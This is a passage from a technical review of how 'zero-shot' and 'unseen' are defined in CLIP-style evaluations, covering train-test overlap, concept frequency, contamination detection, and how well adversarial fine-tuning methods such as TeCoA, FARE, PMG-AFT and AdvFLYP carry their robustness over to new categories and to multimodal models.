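There is even less evidence for multimodal language models. The closest is *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tests vision encoders on naturally occurring difficult images across several tasks, including question answering. SigLIP 2 was consistently more robust than CLIP. Robust CLIP, a version fine-tuned to resist attacks, often did worse than ordinary CLIP, so training against artificial changes can reduce accuracy under natural ones. But the tests mostly used frozen encoders with small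 trained modules for each task, and the paper acknowledges that complete systems may behave differently.

Instruction tuning cannot distort the image features of a model like LLaVA, whose encoder stays frozen, but it can change how the language model uses them. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is trained along with the rest of the model, so the kind of drift that Morelli and colleagues measured is possible. To measure the effect on accuracy under distribution shift, researchers would need to repeat the before-and-after test that Radford and colleagues ran on CLIP. They would tune a complete model on questions about one kind of image and compare its answers about other kinds before and after tuning. No such experiment on a complete model seems to have appeared yet.

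## When is a test category or task really unseen?

A test category can appear in the data used for pretraining, instruction tuning or adversarial fine-tuning. It can also influence the result without any training if researchers look at test accuracy while choosing prompts or settings. A category may be missing from one of these four stages and common in another, so "unseen" is clear only when a paper names the stage.

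### Classical zero-shot learning

In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to describe a stricter test than the one CLIP takes. Researchers divided the categories into a seen set $\mathcal{Y}^s$ for training and an unseen set $\mathcal{Y}^u$ for testing, with no overlap ($\mathcal{Y}^s\cap\mathcal{Y}^u=\varnothing$). Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, describe a common method. Experts give each category a list of attributes, so that a zebra is "horse-like" and has "stripes". The model learns from photographs of the seen categories to predict an attribute vector $\tilde{s}(x)$ for an image $x$. It then assigns a new image to the unseen category whose own attribute vector $s_y$ points in the closest direction:

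$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^u}\cos\big(\tilde{s}(x),s_y\big).$$

This is almost CLIP's rule, with expert attributes in place of text vectors.

The answer set makes this test easier than it sounds. It contains only unseen categories, so a model that has trained on horses cannot mistake a zebra for one. Generalised zero-shot learning removes that help by mixing photographs from both groups and letting the model choose among all the categories. Models then tend to favour the categories they trained on, and researchers usually compensate by subtracting a constant $\gamma$ from the scores of those categories:

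$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^s\cup\mathcal{Y}^u}\Big[\cos\big(\tilde{s}(x),s_y\big)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in\mathcal{Y}^s\}\Big].$$

If $\gamma$ is too small, the model labels zebras as horses, and if it is too large, the model makes the opposite error. Accuracy on unseen categories therefore depends partly on the value someone chooses for $\gamma$.

Even here, "unseen" applies to only one stage of training. These methods start from a pretrained image network, and a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise zebras, one of ImageNet's categories.

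Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" in a broader sense for CLIP, to refer to unseen datasets. They treated these as a stand-in for unseen tasks, but noted that many image datasets don't correspond to any clear real-world task, so a zero-shot test on them mostly measures robustness to distribution shift. They did not try to keep test categories out of pretraining. They collected CLIP's training data by searching for images whose text contained any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories, so they covered the names of ImageNet's categories.

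### Copies of test images

A more serious worry is that the pretraining data might contain the test images themselves. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets and split each one into images with a near-copy in CLIP's training data and images without. If $p$ is the share with a copy, the effect on the reported accuracy is

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=p\,\big(A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

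The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, so copied images could not have raised accuracy much. At the median, a model with 70% accuracy on the clean images would gain less than 0.7 points even if it got every copied image right. The measured effect exceeded 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and the largest was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs.

Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, had by far the most overlap, at 21.5%. CLIP's accuracy on it rose by just 0.2 points, which implies that CLIP did about one point better on the copied images than on the others. Radford and colleagues found that the captions often didn't mention the location, so having seen a photograph in training often didn't give CLIP the answer.

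Radford and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analysis. They could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The copied and clean images may also differ in difficulty, which could hide a benefit from copying. In one video dataset, many of the "copies" were black transition frames, and accuracy on the "copies" was about 20 points lower than on the clean images. A duplicate search also isn't meant to find a different sketch of the same object in the same style, though such a sketch might help a model almost as much as a copy.

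### Images that resemble the test set

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without these close matches to study their effect. They used LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and measured similarity as the cosine between image vectors from an existing CLIP model. Accuracy was higher for images more similar to the training data. A model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of sketches that had a near-copy in the training data, but only 35% of those whose closest match was distant.

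For each test image $t$, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION image $x$ that was more similar to $t$ than that photograph:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(t)\big)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(t)\big).$$

By this measure, the test images were then as different from the retrained CLIP's training data as from ImageNet. For ImageNet Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so close matches in the training data explain roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

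This is good evidence that CLIP does more than look up similar pictures. It doesn't establish that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, because sketches of other objects stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues decided against removing all sketches, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. (Does a tattoo? A small drawing on a mug in an ordinary photograph?)

CLIP's result on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, suggests what happens when an image type really is missing from the pretraining data. Radford and colleagues searched that data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST's. CLIP scored 88%, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The digits are familiar categories, and CLIP is good at reading printed text, but the handwritten images were new to it.

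### How often a category occurs

If almost every test category occurs somewhere in the pretraining data, it makes more sense to ask how often each one occurs. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five public pretraining collections. They counted an image-text pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

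For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count $f$:

$$A(f)\approx a+b\log_{10}f.$$

Each tenfold increase in examples brings the same gain of $b$ points, so a concept with 100 examples needs 1,000 to gain $b$ points and 10,000 to gain $2b$. The pattern remained when Udandarao and colleagues studied a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, although accuracy was lower overall. The pattern describes averages over groups of concepts with similar counts and is less reliable for any single concept.

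They also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not be the only reason, because many rare concepts are species that look much like others and would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

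Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results don't count as zero-shot generalisation. That is fair if the term means recognising unseen categories, which Radford and colleagues had not claimed CLIP could do. The conclusion is also compatible with the LAION experiment, because CLIP seems to need many examples of a category, but they don't have to look much like the test images.

Later work has extended the counting to combinations of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on images whose objects each occur in the pretraining data, but never together, and finds that the frequency of the individual objects still predicts how well CLIP does. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concept phrases and found that later releases were not necessarily better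 at recognising them.

### Concepts missing from the paired data

A multimodal language model can fail on a concept that its vision encoder and its language model have each learned. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 after removing a few everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the image-text examples used to train the two parts to work together. They replaced the usual CLIP encoder, which is already trained on captioned images, with one trained only to classify ImageNet images. That encoder could recognise the missing concepts, and the language model had already learned the words for them.

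The model named the right concept in 87.3% of test images when trained on the full data, but in 21.5% when trained without examples of those concepts. Without them, it described one umbrella as a colourful kite and a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. The pizza description is reasonable, but the scoring required the word "pizza". Some of the drop reflects missing vocabulary rather than a failure to recognise the object. The drop would probably be smaller with a CLIP encoder, whose pretraining data included these words.

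The opposite problem arises when the instruction-tuning data include a benchmark's training split. LLaVA-1.5 was tuned on training questions from VQAv2 and GQA, two standard question-answering datasets. The test questions are new to the model, but it has been trained on thousands of others in the same style, with the same short answers. A "zero-shot" LLaVA-1.5 score on VQAv2 is therefore closer to a fine-tuned score, although VQAv2 was only one of several datasets in the tuning mixture. VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, is a better test of an unseen task for this model because its questions were not in the mixture.

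A new question about a familiar object is harder to classify as seen or unseen. CLIP was trained on many images of cars, but Radford and colleagues found that its accuracy could be close to chance when judging the distance to the nearest car. Gideoni and colleagues mention a subtler case from earlier research, in which models have difficulty counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. Their training covered both chickens and counting, but they can answer from the learned fact that chickens have two legs instead of counting. A list of training categories would not reveal either problem, so a claim about an unseen task has to specify the question as well as the object.

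### Proxy datasets in the average

Overlap at the adversarial fine-tuning stage is easier to spot, because researchers usually name the proxy dataset. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) tuned their method, TGA-ZSR, on Tiny-ImageNet and included that dataset among the 16 over which they averaged robust accuracy. They acknowledge that the Tiny-ImageNet score is "not a strict zero-shot test".

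The Tiny-ImageNet score alone can change a ranking. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR averages 30.9% and the earlier method of Wang and colleagues averages 30.8%, but without Tiny-ImageNet the earlier method leads by 29.9% to 29.6%. Yu and colleagues changed a training setting for this test, which may be why their AutoAttack results are so much higher than the near-zero accuracy that Xing and colleagues measured for TGA-ZSR on pets. Under the weaker PGD-100 attack, excluding Tiny-ImageNet reduces TGA-ZSR's lead only from 9.6 to 9.1 points.

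Leaving out Tiny-ImageNet does not make the remaining categories unseen. All 200 of its categories come from ImageNet, one of the other 15 datasets, and Tiny-ImageNet also shares everyday animals and objects with several more. To find categories that are unseen at this stage, a tester has to compare the datasets' label lists, since two datasets with different names may contain the same categories.

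### Choices during development

Besides checking accuracy on validation sets, Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP's prompts to individual datasets. They wrote "a satellite photo of" for satellite images and put quotation marks around text that CLIP had to read. Adapting the prompts and averaging over several of them raised mean accuracy across 36 datasets by almost five points, about as much as using four times the compute. Anyone could think of the satellite prompt without seeing a labelled image, but would need labels to find out whether it helped.

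Radford and colleagues describe their main set of 27 datasets as somewhat haphazard and "co-adapted" with CLIP's development, and they recommend building a new benchmark specifically for zero-shot tests. CLIP's scores probably overstate what a user would get on a new task at the first attempt, even if they are correct for the datasets tested.

### When the training data are secret

All of these checks require some knowledge of the training data, which many developers don't disclose. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for a test that needs only the model's answers. They deliberately trained open models on benchmark test questions and found that most existing detection methods missed this contamination or gave inconsistent results.

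The paper's own method edits the image so that a different multiple-choice answer becomes correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. A model that has memorised the original answer will tend to repeat it. The table gives accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require looking at the image.

| Model | Original images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.8% | 69.3% |
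| LLaVA-1.5, after three passes through the test questions | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, after three passes through the test questions | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Uncontaminated models do better on the edited images, which often show the relevant detail more clearly, so a drop suggests contamination. The signal is much weaker when the leaked questions make up a smaller share of the training data. When Park and colleagues mixed the test questions of another benchmark into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one pass, accuracy fell from 51.8% on the original images to 50.0% on the edited ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440, which is too few to prove much. The leak hadn't raised the model's score on the original questions either, so it was fairly harmless in this case.

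This method checks for memorised test questions. It can't show whether a closed model was trained on the benchmark's training split, or how many images of wormsnakes were in its training data. Testers can be confident that an image is new to a model if it was taken after the developer collected the training data or has never been published, but the model may still have been trained on other images of the same category.

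People testing a closed model can at least estimate whether a concept is rare in its training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in four public collections were strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), even though their creators had gathered and filtered them differently. CLIP models trained on private data from OpenAI and Google also lost accuracy on "Let It Wag!". A concept that is rare in public web data is therefore probably rare in a closed model's training data too, though this is not evidence that it is absent.

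## Does protection against attack carry over to unseen categories?

A CLIP model fine-tuned on attacked images of one set of categories keeps much of its protection on images of other categories. However, it usually gets worse at recognising those other categories even without an attack, which also limits its robust accuracy. "Unseen" here means absent from the adversarial fine-tuning data, since nearly all of these categories occur in CLIP's pretraining data.

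### TeCoA

TeCoA, the method that Mao and colleagues introduced, stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It starts by turning the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into text vectors $\psi(t_k)$, which stay fixed from then on. The score of category $k$ for an image $x$ is $f_k(\phi,x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$, as in ordinary zero-shot classification, and the loss for an image with label $y$ is

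$$L\big(y,f(\phi,x)\big)=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(\phi,x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\phi,x)}}.$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a PGD attack changes each training image within the budget $\varepsilon$ to make the loss as high as it can. In the second, the optimiser adjusts the vision encoder's weights to lower the loss on those altered images. The whole procedure approximates

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(y_i,f(\phi,z)\big).$$

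To test the tuned encoder on another dataset, researchers replace ImageNet's text vectors with those of the new category names and compute new attacks. Mao and colleagues did this for 15 datasets besides ImageNet. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains an addition to the input without changing the encoder's weights. Full fine-tuning worked better than visual prompt tuning when the loss used category texts, but worse when it didn't.

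The name "TeCoA" can refer to quite different amounts of training. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used two attack steps at a budget of 1/255 for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten attack steps, two epochs and a different optimiser, and some later papers use their settings.

### Why ImageNet's texts can distort other categories

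TeCoA's loss depends only on how an image compares with the 1,000 ImageNet texts. Write $u$ for the image vector and $\hat\psi_k$ for the text vectors, all scaled to length one, and $p_k$ for the probability that the model gives category $k$. Setting aside the constraint on the length of $u$, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\hat\psi_y-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\hat\psi_k.$$

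Training therefore pulls the image towards the text of its own label and pushes it away from the other ImageNet texts. No other text appears in the formula. ImageNet gives photographs of two different sports car models the same label, "sports car", so training pulls them towards the same vector, and nothing in the loss preserves the difference between them. The task in Stanford Cars, one of the usual test datasets, is to identify the exact car model out of 196.

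The results fit this explanation. When Xing and colleagues tuned CLIP on ImageNet with TeCoA, clean accuracy fell from 52.1% to 34.1% on Stanford Cars, but by only about five points on Oxford-IIIT Pets, which shares many dog breeds with ImageNet.

Schlarmann and colleagues also point out that TeCoA can change the lengths of vectors arbitrarily, because cosine similarity ignores length. These changes don't affect classification but can disrupt a language model that uses the same encoder.

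### FARE keeps attacked images near their original vectors

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses neither labels nor texts. Its loss is the largest distance that an attack can create between the tuned encoder's vector for the altered image and the original encoder's vector $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)$ for the clean one:

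$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered image is one of the permitted choices of $z$, so a small loss also means that the encoder still maps clean images close to their original vectors.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this preserves the comparison with any text $t$, including the name of a category that nobody considered during training. If $\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the tuned encoder, then

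$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\Big)\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2.$$

The proof is short. Call the new vector $a$ and the old one $b$. The text vector has length one after scaling, so the change in cosine is at most the distance between $a/\|a\|$ and $b/\|b\|$. Going from one to the other by way of $a/\|b\|$ gives

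$$\Big\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\Big\|\le\frac{\big|\|b\|-\|a\|\big|}{\|b\|}+\frac{\|a-b\|}{\|b\|}\le\frac{2\|a-b\|}{\|b\|},$$

and swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the other half of the minimum.

The same algebra works if $a$ is the tuned encoder's vector for an attacked image. Each text's score can then change by at most $2\|a-b\|/\|b\|$, so the original prediction is certain to survive if the winning text led by more than twice that. This condition is demanding, since a lead of 0.02 in cosine similarity guarantees the prediction only if the attack moves the vector by less than 0.5% of its original length. Most attacks that move it further will not change the answer, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

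The bound holds for every text, but it doesn't limit how far a particular image's vector will move. FARE trains on ImageNet photographs, and the vectors of unfamiliar kinds of images may move much further. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, FARE's clean accuracy on Caltech101's everyday objects was 86.4%, almost the same as the original CLIP's 86.2%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, FARE scored 28.7%, compared with 38.3% for the original CLIP.

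### PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP

PMG-AFT, from the 2024 paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's labels and texts but uses the original CLIP as a guide. It adds two penalties to the loss. In the form that Xing and colleagues give them, they are

$$L_{\mathrm{logit}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P^{\mathrm{Org}}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{clean}}\big).$$

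$P_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the tuned model's probabilities for the attacked image, $P^{\mathrm{Org}}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the original model's probabilities for the same image, and $P_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the tuned model's probabilities for the unaltered image. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. For a photograph labelled "beagle", the original model's probabilities also indicate which other breeds the dog resembles. PMG-AFT therefore retains more of what CLIP learned, but only in relation to ImageNet's texts.

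Xing and colleagues instead changed the training data. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues training CLIP much as in its pretraining, but on attacked images. They took a million image-text pairs from LAION and, keeping the text encoder frozen, trained the image encoder to match each attacked image with its caption among the 256 in a batch. The loss for one image depends on the others in the batch, so the attack alters all of them together.

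The full version of AdvFLYP adds $L_{\mathrm{logit}}$ and a second penalty on changes to the image vectors. The table gives Xing and colleagues' averages over 14 datasets that none of the methods used for tuning. The attack is AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
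| AdvFLYP without penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Full AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The comparison is fairly even because Xing and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on ImageNet, and every model in the table uses the same small encoder (ViT-B/32) and was trained against the same two-step attack at 1/255. The table leaves out TGA-ZSR, which scored close to zero under AutoAttack on every dataset, not only on pets.

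The full AdvFLYP method leads PMG-AFT by 3.8 points. Comparing versions with the same penalties shows how much of this lead comes from switching to web pairs. Without penalties, AdvFLYP leads TeCoA by 2.8 points. With $L_{\mathrm{logit}}$ alone, it scores 37.4%, 3.5 points above PMG-AFT. The penalty on image vectors hardly affects robust accuracy, but used alone it raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

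Captions and images both seem to contribute to the gain. Xing and colleagues had another model write captions for ImageNet's photographs and trained on the captioned photographs in the same way. This also beat the earlier methods, but by less than AdvFLYP did. Using more web pairs improved the results further.

AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT also varies with the categories. Under AutoAttack, AdvFLYP has a robust accuracy of 24.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 14.5% for PMG-AFT, but on Oxford-IIIT Pets it scores 59.9%, compared with 62.4% for PMG-AFT. ImageNet has only a few broad kinds of car, so tuning on it should help more with pets than with cars.

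The rule for ending training may slightly favour AdvFLYP. Xing and colleagues stopped training when robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet had not improved for ten epochs. A model tuned on ImageNet may keep improving on these familiar images after it has stopped improving on other datasets, and so train for too long.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to keep the encoder near its starting point. For example, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses responses from the original text encoder to limit how far each image's vector drifts, in a way that depends on the image.

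### The proxy dataset can matter more than the method

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu et al., 2026) compared TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE on 12 datasets as baselines for a test-time defence. It also used ViT-B/32, with PGD-10 as the attack.

| Model | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% |
| PMG-AFT | 45.7% | 30.7% | 5.6% |
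| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% |

TeCoA's average of 26.4% is probably too low. Its robust accuracy on Flowers102 is listed as 2.49%, the same as its figure for aircraft, which looks like a copying error. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports 21.94% for the same test, which would raise TeCoA's average to 28.0%.

Malik and colleagues don't state the training data or budget of these encoders, but they probably used the ones from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, because their other results at 1/255 match that paper's to within about 0.15 points. That paper tuned its encoders on Tiny-ImageNet with a two-step attack at 1/255. If these are the same encoders, the attacker in the last column has four times the budget used in training.

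Malik and colleagues write that they computed their attacks against the frozen original CLIP. That would make the test easy for a tuned encoder, because an attack designed for one model often works less well on another. But their numbers are similar to those in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which attacked each tuned encoder directly, and this suggests that Malik and colleagues did too.

Xing and colleagues' 14 datasets include all 12 of these, so the two proxy datasets can be compared. The next table averages both sets of results over the 12, with PGD-10 at 1/255 and the corrected figure for TeCoA.

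| Method | Clean, tuned on Tiny-ImageNet | Clean, tuned on ImageNet | Attacked, tuned on Tiny-ImageNet | Attacked, tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.2% | 54.8% | 28.0% | 36.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 45.7% | 57.9% | 30.7% | 38.9% |
| FARE | 54.4% | 63.4% | 22.8% | 24.3% |

Fine-tuning with TeCoA on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet raises robust accuracy by 8.5 points, whereas switching from TeCoA to PMG-AFT raises it by less than three. The same change of dataset raises clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points for all three methods. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 categories, while ImageNet has more than 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The learning rates and stopping rules also differed, so the dataset may not explain all of the gain. Still, a new method tuned on ImageNet could easily score higher than an old one tuned on Tiny-ImageNet without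 being a better method.

### What the model loses outside the proxy dataset

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* compares TeCoA's accuracy on the proxy dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, with its average accuracy on 16 other datasets. Clean accuracy was 70.9% on Tiny-ImageNet and 40.3% on the others. Robust accuracy was 48.6% on Tiny-ImageNet and 22 points lower on the others, at 26.5%, which looks like poor transfer of protection.

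Most of that difference comes from accuracy on clean images. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. For TeCoA this share is 69% on Tiny-ImageNet and 66% on the other datasets, and for PMG-AFT it is 69% and 68%. The tuned models are therefore about as robust on the images they recognise from unseen categories as on those from their training categories, but they recognise far fewer images from unseen categories. The original CLIP's clean accuracy averaged 61.5% on the 16 datasets, so TeCoA lost 21 points there while gaining 13 on Tiny-ImageNet.

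Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for only part of this loss. After training on unaltered Tiny-ImageNet images, CLIP averaged 55.8% on the other datasets, a drop of less than six points. Training on attacked images accounts for the remaining loss of roughly 15 points.

Results vary widely between datasets. TeCoA keeps 80% of its correct answers under attack on STL-10, which has ten broad categories, but only 42% on Stanford Cars. Those car models are both new to the tuned encoder and very similar to each other, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. PCAM, a yes-or-no test on tissue images, raises the average share of correct answers kept, because TeCoA scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 48.2% with one. However, a model that gave the same answer to every image would also score about 50%, and no attack could lower its score.

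### Adversarial pretraining

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with larger encoders and a stronger attack. They attribute it to severe overfitting to ImageNet, whose images they consider too uniform for robustness training. They instead include attacked images in pretraining. Their model, ΔCLIP, learns to match attacked web images with their captions and is not separately tuned on ImageNet.

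ΔCLIP's training was on a much larger scale than fine-tuning. FARE's two epochs on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion image samples in three stages, with the image size rising from 112 to 336 pixels, and the last stage used attacks of up to 8/255. Its training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

For the table below, Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset at 4/255, using two 100-step versions of APGD. TeCoA and FARE were also trained at 4/255. The last two columns show averages over nine datasets that are not ImageNet variants.

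| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

TeCoA beats FARE by seven points on ImageNet under attack but not on the other datasets, as one would expect if its use of ImageNet's labels helped mainly with ImageNet's categories. FARE does much better here than in Malik and colleagues' comparison, where it scored 0.9% at 4/255. The training budget seems to account for much of the difference. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested versions trained at 2/255, and on the same nine datasets FARE averaged 13.2% and TeCoA 19.8%. A ranking of the two methods therefore holds only for a particular training budget.

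ΔCLIP keeps nearly all of its protection outside ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, it scores 88.0% under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. This doesn't show that protection carries over to unseen categories, because ΔCLIP was probably trained to resist attacks on most of the test categories. Its billion-image training set almost certainly includes many captioned photographs of cars, for example. On EuroSAT, however, it scores 5.0% under attack, below FARE's 11.1%, possibly because satellite images are too rare in its training data.

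The results are consistent with the overfitting explanation but don't separate it from other differences between the models. ΔCLIP has a larger encoder than the other models, uses larger images than TeCoA and FARE, and was trained on more data, with stronger attacks and with rewritten captions as well as the original ones. AdvFLYP is a better test of whether varied data helps, because Xing and colleagues kept the encoder, the training budget and the approximate number of images the same, and it gained about three points. Much of ΔCLIP's advantage of more than 30 points must therefore come from its scale or from exposure to attacks throughout pretraining.

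### New categories or new images?

A different dataset usually has both new categories and a new kind of image. The ImageNet variants help to separate these two changes because they show largely familiar categories in unfamiliar ways. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, tuned on ImageNet, and full AdvFLYP, tuned on web images, against PGD-10 attacks at 1/255 on ImageNet and four of its variants.

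| Test set | PMG-AFT, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.7% | 39.4% | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.9% | 41.0% | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 36.9% | 25.1% | 37.1% | 25.4% |
| ObjectNet | 21.5% | 9.6% | 22.4% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 12.3% | 3.0% | 13.3% | 4.0% |

PMG-AFT's eight-point lead under attack on ImageNet disappears on all four ImageNet variants, although the categories are much the same. The lead evidently came from fitting ImageNet's style of photograph. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet is also two points higher than the original CLIP's, which Xing and colleagues take as a sign that the model has partly memorised the dataset's distribution.

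They also conclude that PMG-AFT's protection transfers poorly, because robust accuracy improves less on the variants than on ImageNet. This is true for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where only 45% and 24% of correct answers survive the attack, compared with 64% on ImageNet. But 68% survive on renditions and sketches, so PMG-AFT protects the sketches it recognises as well as it protects photographs, although it recognises fewer of them.

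The opposite test would keep the style of image the same and change only the categories. A researcher could split one dataset's categories into two groups, tune on the first and attack images from both. Adversarial prompt tuning suits this design. It trains a few vectors $v$ that stand before the category's name $c_k$ in the text prompt, and leaves CLIP's weights alone:

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(y_i,s(x_i+\delta,v)\big),\qquad s_k(x,v)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi([v,c_k])\big).$$

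If all categories share $v$, the tester can put it in front of a new category's name without further training. But prompt tuning moves only the text vectors. The vision encoder is unchanged, so an attack can still push an image's vector just as far, and any protection has to come from placing the text vectors where such a push is less likely to change the answer. A placement that works for one group of categories may not work for another.

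*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* warns that prompt tuning, like adversarial fine-tuning, can overfit to its training data and generalise poorly to other images, but it tests only fine-tuned encoders. It also notes that one prompt-tuning method assumes an attacker who knows the model but not the user's prompt. TeCoA faces a stronger attacker in these tests, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable.

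Classical zero-shot learning already divides categories into seen and unseen. When a model chooses among all of them, its accuracy on each group depends on the constant $\gamma$ that researchers subtract from the scores of the seen categories. An attack could ruin accuracy at one value of $\gamma$ partly by shifting the balance of scores between the two groups, and the model might still do fairly well at another value. A comparison of seen and unseen categories under attack should therefore try several values of $\gamma$, since a single value could make a model look more fragile than it is.

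## Does protection carry over to captioning and question answering?

Fine-tuning a vision encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs also partly protects a multimodal language model that uses it. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, LLaVA with a fine-tuned encoder keeps about 40% to 50% of its score on unaltered images in standard captioning and question-answering tests, whereas ordinary LLaVA keeps almost none. The fine-tuned encoder also lowers the score on unaltered images. Encoders that learned to resist attacks during pretraining do considerably better on both attacked and unaltered images.

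### Replacing the encoder

To test whether protection carries over, researchers usually replace a multimodal language model's vision encoder with a robust one and leave the connecting layer and language model unchanged. Those two parts were trained on the original CLIP's output, so the new encoder's output has to match it closely. FARE's loss rewards this directly and TeCoA's does not, which suggests that FARE should lower scores on clean images less. FARE still doesn't guarantee a close match, because its loss constrains a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses a sequence of vectors for different parts of it.

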